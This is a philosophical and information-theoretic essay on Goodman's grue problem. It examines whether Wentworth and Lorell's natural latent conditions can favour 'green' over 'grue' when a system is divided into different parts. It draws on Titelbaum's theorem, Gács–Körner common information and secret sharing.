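The difficulty is where the judgement of independence comes from. John Moreland's version, from the 1970s, shows this clearly because it uses probabilities. He held that we may project a property only if knowing that an emerald has it does not change the probability that the emerald is in the sample. Suppose we have examined 100 of 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. For someone who thinks the other 900 are also green, an emerald has a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample. Learning that it is green doesn't change that chance, but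 learning that it is grue raises it to 100 per cent, because only the examined emeralds would then be grue. Green therefore passes the test and grue fails. Someone who thinks the other 900 are blue gets the opposite result, because all 1,000 emeralds would then be grue and only the 100 examined ones green. Moreland accepted that with suitable beliefs about the sample it could be rational to project grue.

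Stated in terms of the predictive distribution, the requirement is that swapping any two emeralds leaves the distribution unchanged. With only one early and one late emerald, both P and P′ pass, since swapping them turns "green, blue" into "blue, green" and these are equally likely under P′. With two early emeralds and one late one, P still passes because it allows only three greens or three blues. P′ allows "green, green, blue" and "blue, blue, green", but swapping the first and third emeralds in the former gives "blue, green, green", which has zero probability under P′. So P′ fails, and sampling independence distinguishes P from P′, which the natural latent conditions could not do.

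But it can do this because it is not immune to renaming. To exchange the colours of two stones, we have to say which colours of the early and late stones count as the same. If we write the outcomes in terms of grue and bleen and exchange those instead, P′ becomes "all grue or all bleen" and passes, while P fails. A statistician exchanges green with green because she believes that looking at a stone doesn't affect its colour and that nothing about emeralds changes at t. These beliefs are reasonable, and they resemble the fact that Norton thinks licenses the inference, which is that gems of one type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, but are not similarly constant in their grue-like properties. He adds that we must then ask how we know this about gems, and that the answer lies in further inductions within gemology and chemistry. All the evidence for those inductions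 also comes from before t.

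## The view that the problem only moves: redefinitions that mix the parts

Renaming leaves the natural latent conditions unchanged because it leaves the probabilities of each part unchanged, but mixing the parts can change those probabilities. A new part that depends on several old ones can have a different entropy from any of them, and then the mediation and redundancy errors can change too. So a change of description can remove a natural latent or create one, even though everyone still expects the same things to happen. This is an argument for the view that the conditions only move Goodman's riddle. If we project green because the common colour of the emeralds is a natural latent, we still have to say why individual emeralds are the right parts.

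### Two stones that always match

Let X1 and X2 be two fair bits that always agree. They could be the colours of an early and a late emerald, for someone who is sure that the stones match but has no idea which colour they are. The outcomes 00 and 11 have probability 1/2 each, and 01 and 10 have probability zero. The parts share 1 bit of information, the common colour, which is an exact natural latent.

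Someone else might describe the same pair by X1 and D, where D is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. D is 0 if the stones match and 1 if they differ. This description loses nothing, because X2 is the exclusive-or of X1 and D. But D is always 0, so the mutual information between the parts falls from 1 bit to 0. The redundancy condition requires each part to determine the latent, and D can determine only a constant. A constant also satisfies the mediation condition, because X1 and D are independent. The natural latent over the new parts is therefore a constant, which carries no information.

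Mutual information is the sum of the parts' entropies minus their joint entropy. Every one-to-one redescription leaves the joint entropy at 1 bit, but this one lowers the sum by replacing X2, which has 1 bit of entropy, with D, which has none.

A person who thinks in terms of X1 and D isn't confused about emeralds. After seeing a green early stone, she expects the late stone to match and concludes that it is green. She describes what she knows as one uncertain colour plus a rule that stones match, while someone else would describe it as two colours and a hidden variable that connects them.

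### Grue and the date

Now let the two bits agree only 90 per cent of the time, so that 00 and 11 have probability 0.45 each and 01 and 10 have probability 0.05 each. The grue case has this distribution when a stone's colour and its date of examination are separate variables. Suppose people examine half of a mine's emeralds before t, and nine-tenths of the stones in each half are green. Let X1 be 0 for a stone examined before t and 1 for any other, and let X2 be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. An early green stone is grue (00) and a late green stone is bleen (11), so the bits agree exactly when the stone is green, and D is the stone's colour.

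Apart from renaming, there are three ways to divide the four outcomes into two yes-or-no parts.

| Parts | Meaning for an emerald | Shared information if the bits always agree | Shared information if they agree 90% of the time | Exact natural latent at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 and X2 | date and grueness | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | none |
| X1 and D | date and colour | 0 | 0 | a constant |
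| X2 and D | grueness and colour | 0 | 0 | a constant |

The joint entropy at 90 per cent is 1.469 bits in every row. X1 and X2 have 1 bit of entropy each, so they share 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. D has 0.469 bits, so in the other two rows the separate entropies add up to the joint entropy, 1 + 0.469 = 1.469, and the two variables share no information.

With date and grueness as the parts, X1 mediates exactly but has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, while a constant is exactly redundant but has a mediation error of 0.531 bits. The grue speaker has a dependence to explain, because her early stones are mostly grue and her late ones mostly bleen. For the green speaker, colour is independent of the date. Yet the two speakers give every outcome the same probability. If someone instead expects nine-tenths of the stones to be grue whatever the date, grueness is independent of the date, and date and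 colour share the 0.531 bits.

### Alice and Bob with different parts

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observables in the same way. Its conclusion can fail when they don't, as in the matching stones example. Alice uses X1 and X2 as her parts, and her latent is the common colour. Bob uses X1 and D, and his latent is a constant. They agree on the probability of every outcome. Each latent mediates between its owner's parts, and Alice's is also exactly redundant over hers. If the theorem applied, Alice's latent would be a function of Bob's. But Bob's is constant, so knowing it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

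The gap can be as large as we like. If we replace each stone with a tray of a thousand stones, and every stone in one tray matches its counterpart in the other, then Alice's latent contains 1,000 bits, Bob's still contains none, and every error is zero.

The proof fails at its first step, which takes X1 and X2 to be independent given Bob's latent. Bob's constant makes X1 and D independent but leaves X1 and X2 as dependent as before. In the 90 per cent case, let Alice's latent be X1, with redundancy errors of 0 and 0.469 bits over her two parts. Bob's constant has a mediation error of 0 over his own parts. Adding the two errors would limit the remaining uncertainty to 0.469 bits, but the true figure is 1 bit. Over Alice's parts, Bob's constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, and 0.531 + 0.469 gives 1 bit. The theorem is correct, but it requires both people to measure their errors over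 the same parts.

Bob hasn't lost any information that Alice has. X1 is one of his parts, so he can compute her latent as soon as she tells him what it is. But the theorem was meant to guarantee more than this. Alice was supposed to be able to count on her concept being available among Bob's latents without knowing how he thinks. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of the difficulty, saying that people who want to communicate must still work out "which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world". They also suggest that a scientist can protect a concept against future changes of theory by choosing a natural latent. This works if the new theory explains how the same parts are related, but a new theory may well replace the parts.

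### Any variable is natural over some parts

If the parts can be chosen freely, every function f of a system's complete state W is an exact natural latent over some pair of parts. Let the first part be f(W) and the second be W itself. Each part determines f(W), so redundancy holds exactly. Given f(W), the first part is fixed and therefore independent of the second, so mediation holds exactly too.

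The argument works for any function f. If W is the full record of a stone, including its colour and its date of examination, then grueness is an exact natural latent over the pair "grueness" and "full record". The same is true of colour, or of whether the stone was dug up on a Tuesday, when either is paired with the full record. Calling a variable natural over some parts therefore tells us nothing about it unless we name the parts.

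Every exact natural latent consists of information repeated across the parts, so we can't reject W and f(W) as parts just because W contains f(W). According to *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015), two variables have something exactly in common only if we can write them as (U, Q) and (V, Q), where the same non-constant Q occurs in both. For two chunks of a gas, temperature is at least approximately such a Q. The probabilities depend only on the value occurring in both parts, and not on whether physics put it there, as with temperature, or a theorist did, as with grueness in the parts above.

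### When every combination is possible

One could exclude such pairs by requiring every combination of the parts' values to have positive probability. Then only a constant is exactly redundant, as with the person who had some doubt about grue. If we hold x2 fixed and vary x1 over all its values, f1(x1) must always equal f2(x2), so f1 is constant.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) uses a graph to explain how a weaker assumption gives the same result. The graph has a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line between two dots if those values can occur together. Redundancy requires f1 and f2 to agree at the two ends of every line, so a redundant variable has a single value throughout each connected piece of the graph. X1 alone or X2 alone determines which piece the outcome lies in, so the piece is itself a redundant variable,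 and the most detailed one.

Suppose, for example, that each part can be 1, 2 or 3, and that only the pairs 11, 12, 22, 23 and 33 can occur. Four of the nine combinations are impossible, but a path along the lines still connects any two dots, so again only a constant is redundant.

Boege also worked out the case of three yes-or-no variables algebraically. If each of two parts screens off the third variable from the other part, as the weak form of redundancy requires, the third variable can carry information about the parts only if the parts always agree or always differ. Someone certain of green believes that an early and a late emerald always agree in color, while someone certain of grue believes that they always differ.

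The variable that identifies the connected piece is the Gács–Körner common information, which Peter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973 in *Common information is far less than mutual information*. They imagined two people watching a long run of pairs (X1, X2), each pair drawn independently of the others. One person sees every X1, the other sees every X2, and they want to extract the same information without talking to each other. The amount they can extract per pair is zero unless the possible combinations fall into separate pieces, and it equals the mutual information only if X1 and X2 are independent within each piece. This condition for equality is the same as Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent. Csirmaz (2023) gives a compact proof of Gács and Körner's result in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*.

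A thousand independent pairs of bits that agree 90 per cent of the time have 531 bits of mutual information, but the rate at which two observers can extract a common record from such pairs is zero. Larger batches helped in the example of the two coins because every flip in both batches came from the same coin. They don't help here because the pairs are independent of one another.

Csirmaz's proof also limits approximate latents. If the parts have no exact natural latent, no choice of latent Λ brings the two weak redundancy errors, I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), and the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ), all arbitrarily close to zero. For date and grueness in the nine-tenths green mine, a latent that randomly copies X1, copies X2 or records nothing, with probabilities of about 35, 35 and 31 per cent, brings all three down to about 0.16 bits. Other latents may do better, but the largest of the three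 errors cannot fall below some positive amount. For date and colour in the same mine, a constant latent makes all three zero.

In some natural systems, certain combinations of the parts' states are nearly impossible. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a system moves at random from state to state, and over some long period one feature almost never changes while everything else gets scrambled. That feature is approximately a natural latent between the starting state and the later state. If it never changed, the possible pairs of states would fall into separate blocks and the latent could be exact. Even one rare change in the feature joins the blocks, leaving the latent only approximate.

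Requiring the parts to vary freely doesn't rule out arbitrary parts once we allow small errors. Let E be a rare event, say a flaw that affects one stone in a thousand, and let W be the rest of the stone's record, which is independent of E. Let f be any yes-or-no function of W, and replace E with F, the exclusive-or of f(W) and E, so that F differs from f(W) only when E occurs. The replacement is one-to-one, because F and W together determine E. Every combination of F and W is possible as long as every combination of E and W was.

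f(W) can now serve as a latent over the parts F and W. Given f(W), F depends only on the flaw, so mediation is exact. W determines f(W), and F matches it for all but one stone in a thousand, so the redundancy error is at most the entropy of E, which is 0.011 bits. If f is grueness, grueness is a very good approximate natural latent over a genuine factorization with no impossible combinations. Its error is smaller than the 0.04 bits left by batches of five flips of the two coins. The example's only fault is that F, which groups unflawed grue stones with flawed bleen ones, is an absurd choice of part, and neither error measures that.

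### Parts that vary continuously

When the parts are continuous, mixing them can remove any dependence between them, however strong. The two jewellers' measurements have a correlation of 0.9 and share 1.20 bits of information. If the measurements have the same variance, their average and their difference, which are both ordinary quantities to record, are independent and share no information.

A more general method is the Rosenblatt transform. It replaces X1 with U1, the probability of getting a value of X1 no greater than the one that occurred. It then replaces X2 with U2, the probability of getting a value of X2 no greater than the one that occurred, among cases with the same X1. Whatever value X1 has, U2 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, since the chance that something ranks in the lowest 30 per cent of its own group is always 30 per cent. So U2 is independent of X1, and therefore of U1.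 If the probability density is positive everywhere, we can undo both steps, so the transform is a one-to-one redescription. With more than two parts, we rank each part among the cases that agree on all the earlier parts.

In the jewellers example, with measurements in standard deviations from the mean, U2 depends only on (x2 − 0.9x1)/0.44, which measures how far the second jeweller's reading departs from what the first one predicts. U2 replaces the second reading and is independent of the first.

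Running the transform backwards turns two independent, evenly spread variables into parts with any continuous joint distribution, including one with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.999. So for continuous outcomes, how much information the parts share depends entirely on the choice of parts. Discrete outcomes allow less freedom. For example, if four outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, no arrangement in a two-by-two table makes the rows and columns independent.

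The transform's result also depends on the order, because ranking X2 first and X1 second produces a different independent pair. Researchers who train neural networks to find the independent factors behind their data face a similar ambiguity. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023), give the example of colour, which can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or, equivalently, by hue, saturation and brightness. They cite a theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the independent factors uniquely, so a learner needs some prior bias towards certain factors.

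Their own method starts from pairs of images and separates what the two have in common from what is specific to each. In one test, the images in each pair showed the same shape at the same scale and viewing angle, but the floor, wall and object had different colours. The part of the network that stored common information held 1.98 of the 2 bits needed to specify the shape and almost nothing about the colours. So a network can find a shared latent in complex data when it is given the views. But shape counted as common and colour didn't because of how the researchers had paired the images.

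### Why a criterion can't ignore the parts

Since mixing causes the trouble, one might look for a criterion that mixing doesn't affect. It would have to give the same result under every one-to-one redescription of the whole set of outcomes. Such a redescription can replace every name and every division into parts. It preserves only the list of outcome probabilities and, for any given variable, which outcomes that variable groups together.

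Suppose that half the stones in a mine are green and half are blue, and that people examine half of each colour before t. The outcomes "early green", "late green", "early blue" and "late blue" then have probability 1/4 each. If we exchange the names "late green" and "late blue", the variable that grouped early green with late green (colour) now groups early green with late blue (grueness). All four probabilities are still 1/4. So colour and grueness must either both meet or both fail any criterion that stays the same under every redescription.

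The same holds for any two variables when we can match the outcomes in each group of one with equally probable outcomes in a group of the other. When the outcomes are not all equally probable, an invariant criterion can sometimes distinguish the variables. In the mine where nine-tenths of the stones are green, colour has 0.469 bits of entropy and grueness has 1 bit, so a rule that selects the variable with the lowest entropy would select colour over grueness without mentioning parts. But for someone who expects nine-tenths of the stones to be grue, the same rule would select grueness over colour. The rule would also select the rare flaw over both colour and grueness.

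For continuous outcomes, a criterion unaffected by redefinitions that mix the parts cannot distinguish one positive density from another, because the Rosenblatt transform turns them all into the uniform distribution.

Specifying the parts makes it possible to distinguish colour from grueness again. If the parts are colour and date, colour depends on one part and grueness on both. But if a grue speaker takes the parts to be grueness and date, grueness depends on one part and colour on both, for the same reason that she could define "green" by mentioning a date. Any way of telling colour from grueness in the evenly divided mine must therefore depend to some extent on the choice of parts, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are no worse in this respect than any alternative.

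### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010, *Philosophical Perspectives*) proves a related result that needs no probabilities. It concerns evidential favouring, the relation that holds when a body of evidence objectively supports one hypothesis over another, whoever assesses it. Many philosophers believe such a relation exists. Titelbaum considers two requirements on it.

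The first condition, substantivity, is that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another even though the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent. Without this, evidence could only rule hypotheses out. The second, identical treatment of predicate permutations, is that evidence favours neither hypothesis if swapping some predicates of a suitable language turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum proves that no relation satisfies both conditions.

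One of his examples of favouring shows how the proof works. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, and the evidence is that it lies between 1 and 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7". Among the numbers from 1 to 5, two (1 and 3) fit only the first hypothesis, and one (4) fits only the second. We can make these counts equal by splitting 4 into "4 and it is raining" and "4 and it is dry". We then exchange 1 with "4 and it is raining", 3 with "4 and it is dry", and 9 with 6, and leave the other outcomes alone. This exchange turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged.

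Titelbaum shows how to build, for any such trio, a language in which swapping two predicates performs an exchange of this kind. The hypotheses then have the same form, so a relation that treats swapped predicates identically can't favour either one. They are still the same propositions, and what the evidence supports shouldn't depend on the language that expresses it, so the evidence doesn't favour "odd" in the original description either. The proof assumes that there are always more unrelated properties, like the rain, for splitting outcomes. Titelbaum defends this assumption by noting that the successive decimal places of an object's mass would do.

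The theorem doesn't apply directly to the natural latent conditions, because they take probabilities as an input. Probabilities break the symmetry in the example, since drawing a 1 is more likely than drawing a 4 while it rains. Given the evidence, "odd" has probability 3/5 and "between 4 and 7" has 2/5. In the evenly divided mine, the exchange also preserves the probabilities, so they can't break the symmetry.

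Titelbaum's explanation of where the help comes from does carry over. He argues that evidence rules out some possible worlds but can't rank the rest, so any ranking must have been there beforehand. On his account, an initial assignment of probabilities does the same job as a preferred language or a list of special properties. The people certain of green differ from those certain of grue only in that initial assignment.

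Titelbaum argues that we can't learn which properties are special from experience alone. Any procedure for doing so, however informal, takes in evidence and hypotheses and ends with a judgement about which hypothesis the evidence favours. The theorem therefore applies to the procedure as a whole, so the procedure must already treat some properties as special before any evidence arrives.

He extends this to a procedure in which someone starts with a list of properties and some opinions about what supports what, and revises each in light of the other. If the procedure leads everyone to the correct answers from any starting point, it must itself treat some properties differently from others.

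A similar question arises about Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that agents can "agree (or converge)" on the parts. If Alice and Bob would arrive at the same parts from any starting point by reflection alone, the way they reflect must already favour those parts. This is an analogy, since Titelbaum's result is about predicates. He also applies his argument only to people whose evidence stays fixed, and allows that gathering more evidence over time may bring people closer to the truth.

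But the categories for describing new evidence aren't always settled in advance. His example is from the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier proposed a new theory, which used the new term "oxygen", to replace the phlogiston theory. Chemists could not rely on the older term just because it had been in use longer, because they were trying to find out, among other things, which of the two terms described a real division in nature.

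### Objection or description

If every criterion that can tell colour from grueness in all cases needs something beyond the outcome probabilities, then all of them face the objection that they only move the problem. Titelbaum sets out the possible responses for evidential favouring, and each has a counterpart for parts. One could hold that we know the right parts independently of experience, that the world has right parts although nobody can tell that they are right, or that favouring, or naturalness, is relative to something about the person who judges. Titelbaum prefers to make favouring relative, and acknowledges the drawback that two people with the same evidence may then rationally reach different conclusions.

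Relative naturalness would suit Wentworth and Lorell's purpose quite well. Alice and Bob need their concepts to match, and natural latents give them that if they share their parts and their predictions. Relative naturalness suits Goodman's purpose less well. He wanted to know which predictions the evidence supports, and the answer "those that follow from your parts and your probabilities" would not have satisfied him.

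The charge that the problem only moves is still worth pressing, because some moves achieve more than others. Goodman's entrenchment requires a separate history for each predicate, whereas one choice of parts and one predictive distribution give a verdict on every predicate. That verdict is sometimes better than a rule about definitions could give. Titelbaum points out that "at home" applied to him at three addresses in turn during graduate school. The phrase changes its application with the date, as "grue" does, yet it was safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of each day. A ban on predicates that mention dates would exclude "at home". If the parts are successive evenings, and we know when he moved, the natural latent conditions can match his old address on an early evening with his new address on a later one.

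This advantage disappears if we may choose new parts for each predicate. The example of the flawed stones shows that every yes-or-no predicate is nearly natural under some division into parts, so someone who picks the parts after the predicate can get any verdict. The conditions constrain her only if she chooses the parts first and keeps them for every predicate.

Mixing the parts affects whether "green" should count as a more natural concept than "grue" for people who already agree about what they will see. No choice of parts creates or removes a disagreement about whether late emeralds will be green, which is what separates the green projector from the grue projector. Alice and Bob divide the matching stones differently but make identical predictions about them, so nothing they could observe after t would settle which of them has the better parts. Defending the claim that "green" is more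 natural requires a reason for preferring some parts that doesn't rest on a prior judgement about which properties to project.

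## The reply that many choices of parts give the same latent

One reply is that most ways of dividing a system into parts give the same latent, so we rarely need a reason to prefer one. If so, Alice and Bob can choose different parts and still arrive at the same concepts, which would make the assumption of shared parts in Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem much easier to accept. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, their less technical introduction to the subject, makes this argument. An objection in the comments below it is that the argument only moves the problem elsewhere.

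### Dogs, magnets and gases

A single dog is a poor choice of part, because one dog may have three legs although dogs in general have four. Wentworth and Lorell instead use two separate groups of 1,000 or 10,000 randomly chosen dogs as the parts. Each group is large enough to give a decent estimate of the general statistics of dogs, and the groups are roughly independent given those statistics, so the statistics are an approximate natural latent. It hardly matters which dogs go into which group, as long as they aren't sorted. If one group contained only poodles and the other only greyhounds, neither would give a decent estimate of what dogs in general are like.

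Another example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a large grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are nearly independent, so an empty latent is natural over them. When it is strong, most magnets point the same way, and any large enough region shows which way. Distant regions are nearly independent given this shared direction, so the direction is a natural latent over them. Single magnets would not work as parts, because neighbouring magnets remain dependent even given the shared direction. But many choices of well-separated regions do work, and they give approximately the same latent.

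The gas example is the most impressive, because two different kinds of division give the same latent. The energy of an isolated gas is a natural latent between its states at two times, if the times are far enough apart that the other details of the first state no longer help predict the second. It is also a natural latent between two well-separated chunks of the gas at one time.

Some changes of parts change the latent, as Wentworth and Lorell's own example of two pistons shows. Two pistons that contain gas at different temperatures push against each other and settle at about the same pressure. The natural latent over chunks within the first piston consists of the pressure and that piston's temperature, while the natural latent between the two pistons is the pressure alone.

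### The choice of axes

The dog example assumes that we can already tell which things are dogs. To explain how we can, Wentworth and Lorell use clustering, which means sorting things into groups with similar properties, as in Yudkowsky's Thingspace. They imagine a researcher who objects that different axes, i.e. different lists of properties, would give very different clusters. They reply that we can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, and that we get a cluster of dogs whichever of these we use. They say the exact choice should not matter much "so long as we pick a typical wide variety of axes". On this account, whether an animal is a dog is a natural latent over its properties, and the general statistics of dogs are a natural latent over groups of dogs.

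One reader objected that we know to look at fur, barks and genomes only because we already know what dogs are like. Since we could consider nearly infinitely many axes, the reader thought the argument had "passed the buck from choice of object to choice of properties". The reader agreed it was interesting that the relevant axes all give the same cluster for "dog", but did not think this removed the circularity.

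Wentworth replied that a circular definition is harmless if its two halves are different conditions. The equations x = y + 2 and y = x − 2 are equivalent, so they don't determine x and y. The equations x = y + 2 and y = x/2 also define each unknown in terms of the other, but they have the single solution x = 4, y = 2. A clustering program solves a pair of equations of the second kind. One assigns things to clusters given the statistics of each cluster, and the other computes the statistics given the assignments. Together they usually have only a few solutions.

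This is a good answer to the charge that "dog" is circular, but both equations take the data as given, and the data already come as a list of measured properties. Wentworth granted this, writing that the choice of axes is "a separate degree of freedom which has to be handled somehow". He expects that robustness to that choice will handle it.

Zack Davis, who was working on his own account of categories, described the difficulty to Wentworth in another discussion. If we compare whole numbers by size, 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342, so odd and even look like bad categories. But if we compare them by their remainder after division by two, 2 matches 12,342 and differs from 3. Davis remarked that the choice of feature was "doing all the work". He had been recommending categories that form clusters along many dimensions at once. The category of sorters whose business cards read "Vice President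 of Sorting" fails this test, since the title doesn't correlate with any other feature. But Davis now thought that some deeper principle had to explain why many dimensions agree in the good cases.

### A hundred noisy copies

To measure how far robustness goes, let L be a fair bit, and let X1 to X100 be copies of it, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. One copy leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about L, but fifty leave about 0.000005 bits, because their majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, is wrong about once in 770,000 trials. The copies are independent given L, so the mediation error is zero however we group them.

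There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split a hundred copies into two halves of fifty, and L is an excellent natural latent over every one of them. Suppose Alice's parts are the odd-numbered and the even-numbered copies, while Bob's are the first fifty and the last fifty. The translation theorem does not cover them directly, because their parts differ. But L is natural over both divisions, so it can serve as a bridge. If Alice's latent has a redundancy error of ε_A over her parts, and Bob's has a mediation error of ε_B over his, applying the mediator theorem twice gives

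H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ 2ε_A + ε_B + 0.00001.

So in this system Alice and Bob can choose different parts, as long as they agree that each part is a fairly large group of copies.

### The same bits as a list of changes

We can describe the same hundred bits in another way. Let Y1 = X1, and let each later Yi be the exclusive-or of Xi and the copy before it, so that Yi records whether the two differ, as D did for the matching stones. Again this description loses nothing, because Y1 and Y2 give X2, then X2 and Y3 give X3, and so on. It is also a reasonable way to keep records, much as an accountant might write down an opening balance and then each day's change.

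Whether two copies agree depends only on which of them are wrong, not on L, so Y2 to Y100 contain no information about L. If the first fifty Ys are one part and the last fifty are the other, the first part determines L as well as the first fifty copies did, but the second leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about L. The redundancy error therefore rises from 0.000005 bits to 1 bit.

Mediation fails too, because the halves still share 0.72 bits once we know L. Both halves reveal whether X50 is wrong. The first half nearly determines L, which we can compare with X50. The second half shows which of the copies from X50 to X100 match one another, and the copies in the minority are almost certainly wrong. Whether X50 is wrong is an excellent natural latent over the new halves, with a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of about 0.000005 bits.

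Regrouping the Ys does not make L a natural latent again. Y1 can be in only one half, and the other half then contains no information about L. The redundancy error of L is therefore 1 bit for all 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split the Ys. If we decided by counting splits, L would pass on every split under the first description and fail on every split under the second.

Someone could instead prefer the description whose different splits give the same latent. Every even split of the Xs gives L. Cutting the Ys after Y50 gives "X50 is wrong", but cutting them after Y60 gives "X60 is wrong", which is independent of the first. The rule therefore favours the copies over the list of changes. This is a real success for the robustness argument, because the rule ranks two descriptions of the same system without relying on their names. But it does not rank green above grue.

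### A hundred grue readings

In the mine described earlier, half the stones are green, and people examine half of each colour before t. A hundred instruments each read a stone's colour, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of error. The record also includes the stone's date. Colour is now L, and the readings are the Xs.

A grue speaker can use the date to rewrite every reading in terms of grue and bleen. No information is lost, because the rewritten readings and the date together determine the original readings. Each rewritten reading has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about whether the stone is grue. In this mine, a stone is equally likely to be grue or bleen whatever the date, just as it is equally likely to be green or blue. So the date and the hundred rewritten readings have the same joint distribution as the date and the hundred original readings.

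The table gives the errors for a split that puts fifty readings in each half and the date in either one.

| Parts | Errors of colour (mediation, redundancy) | Errors of grueness (mediation, redundancy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary readings and the date | 0 and 0.000005 bits | 1 bit and 1 bit |
| Grue readings and the date | 1 bit and 1 bit | 0 and 0.000005 bits |

Under each description there are about 10²⁹ such splits, and they all give the same latent. A hundred instruments are surely a wide variety, and adding more would not help, because the grue speaker can rewrite the new readings too. The robustness argument favours green if the axes are ordinary readings and grue if they are grue readings.

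The word "typical" in Wentworth and Lorell's phrase doesn't favour ordinary descriptions over grue ones, because typical descriptions, if we count all of them, contain no recognisable colours. Suppose we pick at random a one-to-one rearrangement of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes of the hundred copies. Knowing fifty of the new bits would still leave roughly ten million likely outcomes, and L would be 0 in about half of them. For almost every rearrangement, each half of the new bits therefore carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about L. Only a tiny minority of descriptions make L, or anything else, robust.

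A "typical variety of axes" therefore has to mean typical within some class of admissible parts. All of Wentworth and Lorell's examples rely on such a class, whether it consists of regions of a magnet, chunks of gas, unsorted groups of dogs or the traits that biologists record. Robustness within the class is useful, because people can choose somewhat different parts and still get nearly the same latent. But it gives no reason to admit ordinary readings and exclude grue ones, so the reply needs a separate reason, such as separation in space.

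### Information that no single part holds

Sensible parts can also be too small. Many atoms together determine that something is a dog, but a reader pointed out to Wentworth that the state of a single atom is as consistent with a dog as with a cat or an elephant. "Dog" therefore fails the strong redundancy condition over atoms. Wentworth agreed, and said that he and Lorell were working on the problem. The weak form is too lenient, since it requires only that we can leave out any one atom, and we could leave out far more and still recognise the dog.

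Larger chunks help, but the reader noted that the right kind of chunk depends on the system. Twenty consecutive letters from a book probably tell us more about its topic than twenty letters from random places. But in a tiny, precisely engineered machine, the position of one arm may be consistent with several tasks, while three atoms from different places show which one the machine is doing.

Wentworth would like a condition in between. If most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, then the atoms should be nearly independent given "dog", in some suitable form, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. He noted that constructions based on exclusive-or break the simple version of this claim. For example, toss nineteen coins, and set a twentieth bit so that the exclusive-or of all twenty equals a secret bit. All twenty bits together reveal the secret,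 but any nineteen reveal nothing about it. Many such sets can be combined so that any 2 per cent of a thousand variables reveal the secret while a single variable reveals nothing. Wentworth added that the variables would need exponentially large entropy, so a reasonable bound on their size might rescue the claim.

He is right about the most direct construction. If we make a separate set of twenty bits for every group of twenty variables, each of the thousand variables has to hold about 7 × 10³⁹ bits. But cryptographers, who call the problem secret sharing, can solve it with ten bits per variable, using a scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret is the height at which a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each variable is the height of the curve at a different point off that axis, with all the arithmetic done in a finite number system. If the curve has twenty coefficients, any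 twenty variables determine it, and any nineteen leave every value of the secret equally likely.

No exact scheme can do much better than Shamir's. *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet* (2020) combines a new lower bound on the size of the variables with one that Kilian and Nisan proved in 1990, and shows that Shamir's scheme is within an additive constant of the smallest possible size, even for a one-bit secret. For the example of twenty variables out of a thousand, the 1990 bound is 9.9 bits per variable. The size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so for a dog with 10²⁷ atoms it is about 90 bits per atom. An atom in liquid water has about 4 bits of entropy, so a realistic limit on the size of the variables would at least exclude exact sharing among the atoms of a dog.

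A bound on the size of the variables would not exclude approximate secret sharing. *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) studies the extreme case in which each variable is a single bit. Exact schemes then need a gap of more than a third of all the variables between the number that reveals nothing and the number that reveals everything. The paper shows that the gap can be as small a fraction as we like if we accept a negligible leak and a negligible chance of failing to recover the secret. With enough one-bit variables, for instance, any 1 per cent of them can reveal almost nothing while any 2 per cent almost certainly reveal the secret. Wentworth's claim has to allow for errors anyway, so such a bound cannot rescue it.

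A secret of this kind is also a bad mediator. If parts are independent given a latent, the information a group of them carries about it is at most the sum of what each carries alone. Here each variable alone carries almost nothing, but any 2 per cent of the variables together carry the whole secret. The variables divide into fifty such groups, and each group adds at least about one bit to the mediation error. If 1 per cent of the variables were enough, there would be a hundred groups and the minimum error would double, whereas Wentworth hoped that the error would shrink.

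Natural latents can still exist in such systems. If Shamir's thousand variables are split into two halves, the whole curve is an exact natural latent, since each half determines it and it determines both halves. It is also robust, because every division with at least twenty variables in each part gives the same latent. But the curve contains 200 bits, and the secret accounts for at most 10 of them. If the atoms of a dog encoded "dog" in this way, the natural latent over large chunks would contain much more than "dog". Nobody thinks they do, and Wentworth's claim may well be true of dogs, but the reason would have to be something about how dogs are built, not the size of the variables.

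The list of changes is a simpler case of information that many parts hold jointly. Y1 alone provides 0.28 bits about L, and the other ninety-nine Ys provide none, but all hundred together almost determine it. Because the copies repeated the same information, a change of parts was enough to turn it into joint information. The Ys and the grue readings are single bits, like the copies and ordinary readings they replace, so a limit on the size of the variables would exclude neither redescription.

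## The reply that the probabilities reveal the right parts

Ordinary readings and grue readings allow equally many splits, so counting splits cannot rank one above the other, but the probabilities might. Even without dividing a system into parts, we can use the probability of each complete outcome to work out which variables are independent of one another. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a theory that uses such facts to infer a system's parts instead of assuming them. He hoped it would help distinguish blue from grue.

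### Variables that someone has already chosen

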